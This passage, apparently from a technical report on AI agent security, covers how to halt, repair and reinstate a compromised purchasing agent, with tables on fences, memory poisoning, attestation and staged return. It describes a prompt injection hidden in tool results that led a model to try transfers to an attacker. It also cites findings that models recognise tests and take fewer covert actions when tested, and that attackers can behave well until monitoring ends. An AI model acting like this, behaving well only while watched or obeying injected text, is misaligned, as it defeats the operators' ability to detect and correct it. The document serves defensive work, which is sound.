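| Quiescent | Every listed service has a fence, and the reports account for all relevant work and messages | The fence has rejected the pen order, and the paper and toner orders have receipts |
| Not quiescent | The evidence identifies something that is still open or that got past a fence | At 02:01:15, the pen order has no outcome |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, but nothing is known to be open | The scheduler has not confirmed its fence |

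If one report shows an open order and another report is missing, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the open order alone proves that work has not stopped. A verdict never improves just because time has passed, so an indeterminate result remains indeterminate if the scheduler still has not reported an hour later.

The paper and toner remain on order even after a verdict of "quiescent". The protocol does not undo anything a service accepted before its fence, so the company would have to cancel or return those goods through a separate, authorised process. The protocol also cannot make the agent forget information it has already read or sent elsewhere.

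Zhu and Wang prove that the program never wrongly returns "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. Three of these are that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a service with a working fence, and that the services report accurately. If a developer gave the agent an unrecorded second route to the supplier, the program could return "quiescent" while orders continued through it.

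### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases, and every outcome matched the one they had specified. In seven of them, a worker process acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out an action it had already scheduled.

| Controls in place | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Epoch retired, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
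| Epoch retired and fence installed | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Epoch retired and fence installed, then a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| Epoch retired and fence installed, with a process that had opened the ledger earlier | 1 | Rejected |

The worker had scheduled its action before any of the controls took effect, and events followed the same order in the first three rows. The difference in outcome therefore comes from the fence. Retiring the epoch stopped new grants, but it could not stop an action that was already authorised. The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and rebinding.

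A separately written checker reached the expected result on the records of all 17 cases. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the epoch was retired. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a mismatch would not reveal the change. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

These results show that the software follows the protocol's rules. The actions were harmless entries in a local ledger, and the researchers did not test a live remote provider. It is still unknown whether a commercial scheduler or a supplier's portal could produce the reports the protocol needs.

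### When a service offers no way to check

The example assumed that every order passes through the company's own service. In the original set-up, the purchasing agent orders directly at the supplier's portal with a fixed key. Suppose the portal does not let the company list all pending orders or block orders that the agent has already submitted.

Zhu and Wang show that nobody can then reliably tell whether the agent's work there has stopped. The portal might hold nothing from the agent, or it might hold a delayed order that will go through at 03:00. Until then, the company sees exactly the same thing in both cases. A program that declares the work stopped will be wrong if there is an order, and one that never does so will fail to recognise when the work has stopped. Even a cleverer program would have the same evidence, so the only sound verdict is "indeterminate".

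Querying the service does not always solve the problem. Santos-Grueiro examined a tool that agents use to merge code changes on GitHub. A reviewer approves one version of the code, but the tool has no field for specifying that version. However often the agent checks the current version, someone may still change the code between the last check and the merge. The agent must either risk merging code that nobody reviewed or refuse to merge and block approved work.

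GitHub's programming interface lets the caller specify the approved version when requesting a merge, and rejects the merge if the code has changed. Without that condition, all 25 test requests merged the changed code. With it, none did, and all 25 approved merges went through. A supplier could offer similar protection by letting customers specify the authority each order depends on and checking that authority before accepting the order.

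Zhu and Wang let an operator escalate or contain an indeterminate case, but not count it as stopped. The company could ask the supplier to close the account and provide a signed list of every order it has accepted or still holds. This would supply the missing evidence if the supplier's records are complete. If the supplier enforces a deadline on pending orders, the company could instead wait for it to pass, allowing for differences between clocks. Cancelling the fixed key prevents new logins but may leave earlier orders in place.

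The company can also block a purchase at points it controls. Its accounts department could hold payment on any invoice without a matching approved order, and its warehouse could refuse the delivery. These measures limit the loss, but the company might still owe the supplier if the order was valid.

Stopping work in progress is easier to prepare for before an incident. If the company's order service holds the supplier's key and the agent never sees it, the company can install a fence there without the supplier's help. The fence would stop every order the service had not yet forwarded. The company would still depend on the supplier to stop orders already at the portal.

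## Repairing an agent's credentials, memory and tools

After revoking a compromised agent's access and stopping its work, the operator still has to repair the agent's host, memory and tools, and anything else the compromise has spread to, before considering whether to let the agent return.

### The steps in order

Suppose an intruder breaks into the purchasing agent's machine on 3 March and alters the tool that compares quotations. On 10 March he adds a note to the memory store saying that a supplier he controls needs no second approval. The agent places its first fraudulent order on 18 March, and the security team notices on 20 March.

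| Step | In the example | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain | Suspend the identity, stop renewals and disconnect the machine without switching it off | The later steps take time, which the intruder could use to place orders or hide his tracks |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copy the disk, the contents of working memory, the logs, the instructions and the memory store | Rebuilding would destroy them |
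| 3. Estimate when the compromise began | Find the earliest sign of tampering, on 3 March | The date determines which snapshots are safe and which secrets the intruder could have read |
| 4. List the secrets | Include everything the agent or its machine could read from 3 March onwards | The old machine's settings show what it could reach, and the team can replace only the secrets it knows about |
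| 5. Rebuild | Set up a new machine from trusted copies | The new secrets need a safe place to go |
| 6. Rotate the secrets | Replace every secret on the list and invalidate the old ones | An intruder with a working secret could undo later repairs |
| 7. Check descendants | Find whatever the false note and the altered tool produced | Nobody can now use an old secret to create more |
| 8. Reconcile external effects | Compare orders, payments and messages with what staff requested | The team now knows which other agents may have acted on false information |

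The team can take urgent actions early. It should try to cancel a fraudulent order as soon as it finds one. It can invalidate old secrets during step 1 if the company can tolerate the interruption, but it should not install the new ones until the new machine is ready.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance for incidents of every kind. Published as SP 800-61 Revision 3, it replaced the 2012 edition and follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond covers containing and eradicating an incident, estimating its extent and protecting the integrity of the evidence. Recover includes checking backups before restoring from them and checking the restored systems.

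The first four steps in the table belong mainly to Respond, and rebuilding belongs to Recover. Rotating secrets and checking descendants serve both functions, because they remove what the intruder left behind and prepare the agent for use. The framework lists outcomes and does not prescribe these eight steps, so an operator has to work out how the outcomes apply to an agent's memory or to skills the agent has written.

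### Evidence and the restore point

A copy of the disk may not show why an agent acted, so the team also needs the instructions the model received, the memory records and tool descriptions in its context, its replies and the exact model version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) describes a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model. A team that mistook one for the other could retrain or replace the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. Asking the agent for its reasons does not solve the problem, because even a fluent answer may omit the record that influenced the agent.

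L3M, the runtime described earlier, keeps much of this evidence in a log that the agent cannot write to. The log starts with the agent's standing instructions and records every message, tool call and result. When an operator rewinds an agent to an earlier point, the system designed by Eisenach and colleagues adds a marker instead of deleting the later entries, so the evidence survives the repair. The team should still store a copy elsewhere, since an intruder who controls the machine might alter the program that writes the log.

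The restore point is the moment to which the operator returns the agent's stored state. Suppose the company takes a snapshot of the purchasing agent every Sunday, on 1, 8 and 15 March. If the team assumes that the compromise began with the first fraudulent order on 18 March, it will restore the snapshot from 15 March, which already contains the altered tool and the false note. The agent may then handle a dozen ordinary quotations correctly, because the note concerns only one supplier. When that supplier sends its next offer, the agent will skip the second approval again, despite its new credentials.

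Chen and colleagues warn that unsafe state can stay dormant until a later task activates it, so an uneventful trial run does not show that a snapshot is safe. Inspecting memory entries one at a time can also fail. In one attack they describe, each stored fragment looks harmless, and the forbidden meaning appears only when the agent combines them.

The 8 March snapshot predates the false note but contains the altered tool, whose results may already have entered the agent's memory. Only the 1 March snapshot predates the known intrusion. If the evidence gives only a range of dates, the team should choose a snapshot taken before the range begins.

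Restoring the older snapshot, from 1 March, loses 19 days of prices and supplier notes, and may bring back a spending rule that the company withdrew on 12 March. The team can recover the prices from suppliers' original quotations, which is safer than copying the agent's notes about them. The team must also reapply any legitimate changes to rules and permissions made since the snapshot.

### Cleaning in place or rebuilding

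To clean an agent in place, the team removes the changes it has found and keeps everything else. This is fast and preserves recent work, but any change the team misses remains. Rebuilding discards the old installation and starts from copies the team has reason to trust, so it also removes changes nobody has found.

| Part | Trusted source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A reviewed version, built on another machine | The intruder may also have changed the code repository |
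| Instructions | The approved text, not the copy the agent was using | The approved text may have caused the failure |
| Tools | Fixed versions, including the descriptions that the model reads | The provider of a remote tool can change it without notice |
| Model | The exact version that the company tested | The provider may have withdrawn it |
| Memory | A snapshot from before the compromise, or original documents | Later legitimate entries are missing |

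Rebuilding is the safer choice after an intrusion on the host, because the intruder could have changed anything there, including the tools the team would use to look for changes. Cleaning in place can be enough if a thief found an access token in a log file and the evidence shows that the thief never reached the machine. In that case, the team has to revoke the token and stop the software from writing tokens to the log. Cleaning can also be enough for a single false memory entry if complete records show who wrote it and which agents read it.

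An agent rebuilt from a trusted copy can repeat the original mistake if that copy contains the fault. To prevent another two-year paper order, someone has to change the agent's instructions or limit the quantities it can order.

Operators must also know what their software keeps when they remove an agent. In L3M, retiring an agent deletes its permissions and working directory but keeps its inbox and a branch of stored files, which includes programs the agent wrote and rules for how it reacts to events. A separate operation, collecting, deletes these. An operator can also start a new agent from an earlier point in the old one's log, but the new agent inherits that branch. Someone must therefore check the inherited files even if the chosen point is before the intrusion.

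### Rotating the secrets

The list for the purchasing agent starts with its private key, its refresh token, the tokens of its two sub-agents and the fixed key to the supplier's portal. It should also include passwords in configuration files, keys that staff pasted into a chat with the agent, and every secret that the agent's identity could fetch from the company's vault, its central store for secrets. The team cannot limit the list to secrets that someone misused, because copying a file may leave no trace.

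An intruder who still has access to a machine can steal any new secrets installed on it. Suppose the team finds the intruder's program on 20 March, deletes it, and installs a new supplier key on the same machine at 11:05. If he left a second program there, he can read the new key a minute later. The company would then have to rotate the key again, and until it discovered the theft, it would treat his orders as genuine.

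Many vaults rotate secrets automatically and deliver the new value to any program with permission to read it. If the old machine still has that permission, it will receive the replacement even if nobody copies a key by hand. The team therefore has to withdraw the machine's access to the vault before rotating anything stored there.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) shows why old secrets should stop working quickly. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed, an agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret and began taking data from a Microsoft vault five minutes after the search started. In a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, an agent found eight of nine planted credentials. One was a key that the researchers had deleted in the next version of the code. The key remained in the code's history, so only revocation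 would have made it useless.

The article recommends checking which applications use a secret before replacing it, to avoid an outage. Afterwards, the team should look for keys, accounts and roles that the exposed identity created. If the intruder used the purchasing agent's account to create a new key on 12 March, that key would still work after the team replaced all the original ones.

Companies often fail to revoke leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this mainly to security teams lacking a repeatable process for handling leaks. The figures cover many kinds of secrets, not only those that agents use.

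The supply is also growing. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in the previous year.

### An experiment with withdrawn memories

When a newer fact contradicts an older one, many memory systems mark the old fact as invalid and keep it for their records instead of deleting it. An operator can repair a false note this way only if the system stops giving the invalid note to agents. Shen and colleagues tested this with Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee in the experiment mentioned earlier.

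Each of nine scenarios included a withdrawn policy that allowed a harmful action and a current one that prohibited it. In one, the withdrawn policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Kimi-K2.6, answered an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each model was tested ten times on each scenario.

Only Graphiti, with its default settings, and mem0, with its filter for expired records turned off, returned both policies. The models received the text of both with no label showing which was valid. The table shows how often the models then chose the unsafe action, out of 810 trials per entry.

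| Defence | Graphiti | mem0, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| A check on the action after the model has chosen it | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| A filter that excludes records marked as withdrawn | 0% | 0% |
| The filter and the instruction together | 0% | 0% |
| A separate guard between the memory and the agent | 0% | 0% |

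The instruction helped little because the model had no information showing which policy was out of date. More capable models were not reliably safer. Across both systems, the rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, two models in the same tier. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents act on old policies in ordinary use.

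A filter also works only if the memory system marks withdrawn information. When the researchers supplied ordinary text stating that a policy had changed, mem0, langmem and cognee did not mark the old policy as withdrawn in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti did so in four and Zep in six, but Zep did not expose the mark to applications, so they could not filter by it.

The researchers' guard tries to fill this gap by comparing the returned facts and, when two conflict, withholding the older one. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810. It sometimes withheld valid facts. On Graphiti and cognee, it did slightly worse than no defence when the text carried no reliable marks.

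A further test gave agents decoy tools, including a file reader, a command line and a channel for sending data out. The tools only recorded attempts to use them. Under each of four conditions, each of nine models ran each of four scenarios ten times, for 360 runs per condition.

| Defence | Runs with a dangerous tool call | Runs in which a secret left the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 9 |
| Filter on withdrawn records | 8 | 0 |
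| Separate guard | 8 | 0 |
| Block on dangerous commands at the tool | 62 | 7 |

The block at the tool refused nine commands, but the withdrawn policy had encouraged many actions that the block's rules did not classify as dangerous. The remaining eight calls under the filter and the guard cannot have come from the withdrawn policy, because the models never saw it. In these tests, stopping a withdrawn memory was reliable only before the agent read it.

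### Derived state

Even the filter failed once a decision based on the withdrawn policy had been stored. Shen and colleagues tested this using 356 runs on Graphiti in which an agent had followed the policy and its decision was stored as a new record. The filter removed the old policy but not the new record, which nobody had marked as invalid. In three later tasks, new agents using the filter chose the unsafe action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs.

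The result was much weaker when the agent's decision passed through Graphiti's normal process for adding text. That process kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those 43 as superseded. Of the 22 that stayed active, 19 led the next agent to the unsafe action despite the filter.

Having a second agent review the action rarely helped if both agents used the same memory. The researchers had one agent carry out a task and a second agent search the memory separately and say which action the policy required. Without the filter, the reviewer chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent chose it. Filtering every agent's search eliminated unsafe actions, but this test started with a memory that contained no earlier decisions.

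The new records are descendants of the withdrawn policy, meaning stored items that an agent produced from it. By 20 March, the purchasing agent's false note about the second approval could have several:

- a monthly summary that lists the supplier as "pre-approved"
- a skill, or saved procedure, that sends the supplier's orders straight to payment
- a cached plan for the next nightly job
- a shared file of preferred suppliers
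- a note in the accounting agent's own memory

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting something from an agent's memory usually changes one index and leaves summaries and other copies behind. It cites a benchmark in which current systems scored 3% on tasks that tested whether a change reached the entries that depended on it. In another study it describes, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but had lost its source performed worse than an empty one, because nothing remained that could correct the conclusion.

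One repair method first withdraws everything known to derive from a compromised item, then restores each piece only after someone has validated it and everything it was based on. An accounting agent, for example, would temporarily lose its supplier notes, but it could not act on a false one while the team was still checking. If the notes stayed in use while the team checked them one by one, the agent could copy a false entry into a new record.

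A sub-agent can keep its delegated authority if one independent grant remains, but a summary based on nine sound notes and one false one may still be wrong. The team should regenerate the summary from the nine sound notes. A skill learned from a bad record needs the same treatment, because the agent can keep using it after someone deletes the record.

All this depends on records of each item's sources. If the agent's software did not keep them, the team can search for the supplier's name, but that would miss a general rule such as "new suppliers need no second approval". The team can instead withdraw everything the agent wrote after 3 March, and everything other agents derived from it, then rebuild what the company needs from original documents.

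Researchers have published little evidence on how well such repairs work. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that only 27 included any way to roll back decisions based on bad state. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The count is approximate and not exhaustive, although the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects.

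In those works, "rollback" can mean restoring stored data, compensating for a half-finished task, or undoing an action outside the system, such as a payment. A company that says it has "rolled back" the purchasing agent may have only restored stored data.

Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to cover every place where the bad information could become active again, because an attacker needs only one successful path. For a rollback claim to be useful, the team therefore has to state which descendants of that information it found, how it searched, which ones it deleted or regenerated, and which it tested. For example, the team might report that it restored the memory to 1 March, found and withdrew 14 derived records, tested the accounting agent with a new offer from the supplier, and could not inspect the supplier's own systems. "Restored to 1 March" alone describes only the purchasing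 agent's store, and the accounting agent could still hold the false note and pass it back.

### External effects

Restoring a snapshot resets the agent's memory but does not undo its effects on other systems. Eisenach and colleagues state that rewinding an agent in L3M restores the files it changed but does not undo web requests or retrieve other data already sent from the machine. The team therefore has to compare its order records with supplier, delivery and payment records, then decide what to do about each difference.

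The restored memory can cause new errors. Suppose the agent legitimately ordered printer paper on 5 March. The snapshot from 1 March does not include that order, so the rebuilt agent may see low stock and order the paper again. Ding and colleagues describe the same danger with saved checkpoints, where a restored agent may repeat a payment or reuse an approval. To prevent this, the system must keep a record of completed actions outside the snapshot and give the agent the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

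Recovery is harder when the agent crashes during an action such as placing an order, because the supplier may have received the order before the agent could record the reply. Giving each order a unique number helps if the supplier rejects duplicates. Otherwise, someone has to ask the supplier whether the order exists before the agent tries again.

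## Conditions for letting an agent return

Once the team has repaired the purchasing agent, the company must decide whether to restore the agent's access. It can set one or more gates, which are conditions the agent must meet before the issuer grants new credentials. The gates in use are a fixed wait, fresh attestation of the host, proof that the cause of the compromise is gone, a test of the agent's behaviour, approval by a person who does not operate the agent, and a return with reduced rights that widen over time.

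The standards described earlier for OAuth revocation, X.509 certificates and SCIM define how to withdraw access, but none specifies what an operator must establish before restoring it. Operators therefore have to write most of the conditions for an agent's return themselves.

The table shows, for each kind of problem, whether a gate would keep out an agent that still has it. For proof of the fix, it shows what the team would have to prove.

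| Gate | Stolen credential | Hostile instructions | Altered stored state | Compromised host | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | No, the thief can wait too | Only if the hostile text has gone by then | No | No | No |
| Fresh attestation | Yes, if the thief has no approved machine | No | Only for files it measures | Yes, for changes it measures | No |
| Proof of the fix | Every verifier refuses the old credential | The text has gone, and similar text no longer works | The false entries and everything derived from them have gone | The machine is new and has new secrets | Someone has changed the instructions or limits |
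| Behavioural test | No | Yes, for text like that in the test | Only if the test triggers the false entry | Only if the intruder acts during the test | Yes, for the situations in the test |

The other two gates are independent approval and reduced rights, neither of which detects a compromise. The approver judges the evidence from the gates in the table, and reduced rights limit the loss if that evidence is wrong.

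### Return after a fixed wait

A fixed wait suits a fault that ends by itself, such as the downtime that gets a validator jailed on Cosmos. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) applies a fixed wait to agents that misbehave. The protocol checks each action before an agent carries it out. In a demonstration, it locked an agent for 300 seconds after refusing three of its actions.

The agent in the demonstration used the language model DeepSeek-R1:8B and had tools for checking the weather and transferring money. Fernandez hid an instruction in the weather results to send money to an attacker. The model followed the instruction twice, and the protocol rejected both transfers. The protocol then rejected a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars because the demonstration gave all transfers the same high risk score, and this third rejection triggered the lock.

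When such a lock ends, the agent has the same model as before, and the weather tool may return the same hostile text. The protocol would still refuse the transfer because of its risk score, so the agent's return is only as safe as that check. The wait slows repeated attempts and gives a person time to step in, but it provides no evidence that anything has changed.

### What attestation shows

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe how one system can judge whether another is in its intended state. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document as RFC 9334, for information and not as a standard. Applied to the purchasing agent's new machine, its method works as follows:

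1. A protected component measures the software on the machine, typically by calculating a short fingerprint of it. Each layer measures the next before starting it, so the start-up code measures the boot loader, which measures the core of the operating system. The chain can extend to the agent's program.
2. The machine signs these measurements and sends them as evidence.
3. An appraiser compares the evidence with reference values, such as the fingerprints of approved versions. (The RFC's own word is "verifier", which in this context would be easy to confuse with a service that checks tokens.)
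4. The issuer receives the appraiser's result and applies its own policy to decide whether to grant a credential.

If the intruder changed the operating system or the agent's program before the last start, the machine's fingerprint will differ from the approved one and the issuer can refuse access. A match alone does not entitle the machine to access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that admits only laptops it owns and refuses others from the same manufacturer, even if they are healthy. The issuer should likewise refuse a banned agent even if its host's fingerprint matches.

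The evidence must also be recent. In the RFC's "passport" arrangement, the machine keeps the appraiser's result and can show it to several services, so it might present a result from before the intrusion. The issuer can prevent this by sending an unpredictable number that the machine must include in newly signed evidence. Even then, only the signature is sure to be new, because the machine may have stored the measurements when it started. The company should therefore restart the machine and measure it again. The machine's state can still change immediately after the measurement, and the RFC acknowledges that no freshness check can prevent this.

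Attestation covers only what the component measures. The RFC allows measurements of a machine's working memory, which is different from the store of notes called an agent's memory. The company could fingerprint that store too, but the fingerprint would change as soon as the agent wrote a legitimate note. A match would show only that the store is identical to the copy the team approved. If the team had approved the 15 March snapshot, the store would pass even though it contains the false note about the second approval.

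Checking that an agent's instructions are unchanged does not show that they are safe. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check of an agent's model, its tools and a fingerprint of its standing instructions before each run. This would detect a replaced tool or an altered instruction. It would still accept approved text that had caused a failure, such as the instructions that led the agent to order two years' supply of paper, and it could not detect a hostile quotation that the agent reads after the check. The design was a simulation that did not measure the host. It also does not recheck agents in another organisation when a request later reaches them.

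Some researchers attest what an agent does as well as what it runs on. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) compares the observed actions of agents on high-performance computers with limits derived from their authorised jobs. Such a check could detect the purchasing agent trying to read payroll data, but it might pass an order for 400 laptops if the job permits orders and sets no limit on quantity.

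Records of good behaviour need attestation too. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signed log shows which key signed it but not which program was running. An intruder who replaced the agent's program could produce a well-formed log showing good behaviour throughout the trial period.

### Showing that the cause has gone

An agent that has stopped misbehaving may still contain the cause of the misbehavior. Chen and colleagues argue that people cannot tell from measures such as the rate of blocked attacks whether someone repaired the cause or only stopped the event. An approver should therefore ask what caused the incident, what the team changed, and how the team knows the change worked.

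For the false supplier note, the team can submit its report on the records it withdrew and the tests it ran. It should also repeat the test with another supplier and different wording, since a repair that blocks only the original name would pass the original test. If the team never found the cause, this condition is not met, and a rebuild from sources older than the incident is safer.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) requires every confirmed failure to become a compulsory case in the tests for return. The framework is for robots and has not been empirically validated, but this rule transfers easily to software. Without it, an agent could pass a new set of tests because none of them resembles the incident.

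The test should be repeated after the agent resumes work, because writing new memories can bring an overlooked false entry back into use. In a survey drawing on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence about how agents behave at that stage.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the repaired agent handles 300 test purchases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that places 200 orders a day and fails 1% of the time makes two bad orders a day on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

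The bound holds only for work like that in the test. If one quotation in 1,000 comes from the supplier in the false note, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none from that supplier. Giving the agent one quotation 300 times would not help, because those trials are not independent evidence about how it handles other quotations.

Some proposed gates are much less strict. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes one that automatically approves an agent with a pass rate of 95% or more, requires human review from 80% up to 95%, and rejects anything lower. An agent could therefore fail 15 of 300 tasks and return without human review. The gate does not operate in test environments, so an agent with a live supplier key in one would bypass it.

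A low failure rate in tests does not tell the company how likely it is that the agent is still compromised. That also depends on the probability before the test, *q*, and on the share of compromised agents that the test catches, *s*. If sound agents always pass, the probability that an agent is compromised after passing is:

*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)]

For illustration, take 1,000 repaired agents of which 20%, or 200, are still compromised.

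| Result | Test catches 90% of compromised agents | Test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agents that fail | 180 | 20 |
| Compromised agents that pass | 20 | 180 |
| Sound agents that pass | 800 | 800 |
| Probability that an agent that passed is compromised | 20 / 820 = 2.4% | 180 / 980 = 18% |

The last column could describe a dormant compromise such as the false note, which only one supplier's offers trigger. Passing the test then reduces the probability of compromise only from 20% to 18%. Repeating the test would add little, because an agent that passed because nothing triggered the compromise would pass again for the same reason.

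### Agents that recognise a test

A test also catches fewer compromised agents if they behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

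A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models took fewer covert actions when aware of being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Neither study concerned agents repaired after a compromise, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both.

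These results weaken the case for a separate test that the agent can easily identify. A test that uses recorded quotations and runs with the usual tools at the usual hours should be harder to recognise. Better still, the agent can work on live requests while a person decides whether to carry out its proposals. Neither method is guaranteed to reveal a dormant trigger.

### Choosing between a repaired agent and a rebuilt one

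The company can use the remaining probability of compromise to choose between a repaired agent and a fresh rebuild. Let *p* now be that probability, *L* the loss if the agent is still compromised, and *C* the extra cost of rebuilding, including the delay. The company should return the repaired agent only if:

*p* × *L* < *C*

With the illustrative 2.4% chance and a loss of 500,000 dollars, the expected loss from returning the repaired agent is about 12,000 dollars. The company should therefore rebuild if doing so costs an extra 9,000 dollars, but returning the repaired agent is cheaper if rebuilding costs an extra 20,000. With the 18% chance left by the weaker test, the expected loss rises to about 90,000 dollars, so rebuilding is worthwhile in many more cases.

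This rule assumes that rebuilding removes the compromise. If a rebuilt agent still has a 1% chance of being compromised, rebuilding lowers the probability by only 1.4 percentage points, and the threshold falls to about 7,000 dollars. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that operators can in principle quarantine and rebuild an agent's memory or configuration if it contains hostile content. But hostile behaviour may also come from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and rebuilding the agent with the same model would bring that behaviour back.

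The company may also decide that neither version is worth the risk. If a rebuilt agent's expected losses exceed its savings, it should stay suspended until there is better evidence or a safer design.

### Who may approve the return

A compromised agent must not be able to trigger its own reinstatement, because an attacker who controls it could then get it reinstated. Even without the right to lift its own suspension, a purchasing agent might file a ticket with a help-desk agent that has that right, or write the repair summary that a person uses to make the decision. The reinstatement service should not accept the ticket or the summary as approval.

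In the draft status protocol by Gosmar and colleagues, a monitoring program can override what an agent reports about itself, and an operator can override the monitoring program. Only a party of equal or higher rank can lift a restriction. However, the "operator" may be a program acting for a person, so a company that wants a human decision must require one separately. The draft also does not specify what evidence the operator needs.

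GDP Labs lets operators suspend and revoke agents through a gateway, but not reactivate them there. To restore an agent, an administrator needs explicit access to the underlying identity provider, which prevents accidental reactivation through the gateway. This separates the two powers technically, but provides little independent review if the same person holds both.

The approver should also not be under pressure to restore service early. While the agent is suspended, the head of purchasing has to find staff to place its orders by hand, so she has a reason to accept weak evidence. Someone in security or finance could decide instead, with access to the original logs and test results and not just her department's account of them. If the company can't wait, that person could immediately let the agent compare prices but not place orders.

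### Returning rights in stages

Eide and Holt propose that a suspended system return in steps. It first works in shadow mode, where a person confirms every consequential action before it takes effect. It then goes through a supervised trial with a set length and range of tasks. Before it regains its authority, an audit must cover the record, the cause and the repair. A system that has lost its authorisation altogether must also pass the full certification again.

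The company could adapt this plan as follows. The limits and periods are illustrative.

| Stage | What the purchasing agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, one week | Propose orders, which a buyer checks and places | The buyer finds no harmful proposal |
| Supervised trial, two weeks | Place orders of up to 500 dollars with known suppliers, to a total of 2,000 dollars a day | The independent approver accepts the audit |
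| Limited service, two months | Place orders of up to 5,000 dollars, to a total of 20,000 dollars a day | The approver reviews the record and agrees to full rights |

The daily totals matter because an agent limited only per order could place hundreds of small orders. They also change the earlier calculation. With an 18% chance of compromise and a possible loss of 2,000 dollars, the expected loss is 360 dollars per day of the trial, provided that the agent has no other way to cause harm. Staged return is most useful where testing is weakest, because the totals limit the loss from a compromise that the tests missed.

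*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that such limits are in force. A known program surrounds the agent, checks its inputs and outputs, and produces a fresh attestation for every response. The attestation could show a supplier that the company's order check ran, without revealing the agent, but it would not show that the check was adequate.

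An agent's rights should narrow automatically when a problem appears and widen only after human review. Eide and Holt argue for this difference because an unnecessary restriction can be undone, while harm from excessive rights may be permanent. A long period of good results makes an agent eligible for review but does not widen its rights, because the agent may have had easier tasks or learned to satisfy the measure without behaving better.

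People may disagree about whether the agent made some decisions well. One buyer may regard six months' supply of paper as prudent and another as wasteful. If evaluators cannot score a quality consistently, Eide and Holt remove it from the certification test and require a human to supervise it during operation. By this rule, a buyer would continue to approve unusual quantities after the agent had regained its other rights.

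An attacker who knows the schedule can behave well until the last stage ends. In one of Fernandez's experiments, an adversary who knew the scoring rules kept every request within policy, so the protocol had nothing to refuse. A monitor that tracked how often requests reached the protocol's limits flagged the change before that rate fell to zero. If the purchasing agent suddenly stopped placing borderline orders, that would be a reason to look more closely. Random checks should continue after the agent has fully returned.

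### Repeated removals, false alarms and appeals

An agent that passes every gate may have to be removed again. The second removal is evidence that the repair or the test was inadequate, so the company should raise its estimate of the probability of compromise before testing above the earlier 20%. If it raises the estimate to 50%, an agent that passes the test, which catches 90% of compromised agents, still has a 9% chance of being compromised. With a possible loss of 500,000 dollars, the threshold for rebuilding rises from about 12,000 to about 45,000 dollars.

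Limiting how many times an agent can return prevents a cycle of quick repairs and new incidents. The company might require a rebuild after a second confirmed compromise from the same cause and permanent retirement after a third. The count must persist across restarts and include only confirmed compromises. If unconfirmed alarms counted, an attacker could trigger them until the agent had no returns left.

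Strict tests can exclude sound agents too. An agent with an ordinary error rate of 0.5%, which the company may consider acceptable, has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The earlier table assumed that sound agents always pass. If 5% of them fail, the test that catches 90% of compromised agents excludes 180 compromised and 40 sound ones. The test that catches 10% excludes 20 compromised and 40 sound ones, so two-thirds of the agents it excludes are sound.

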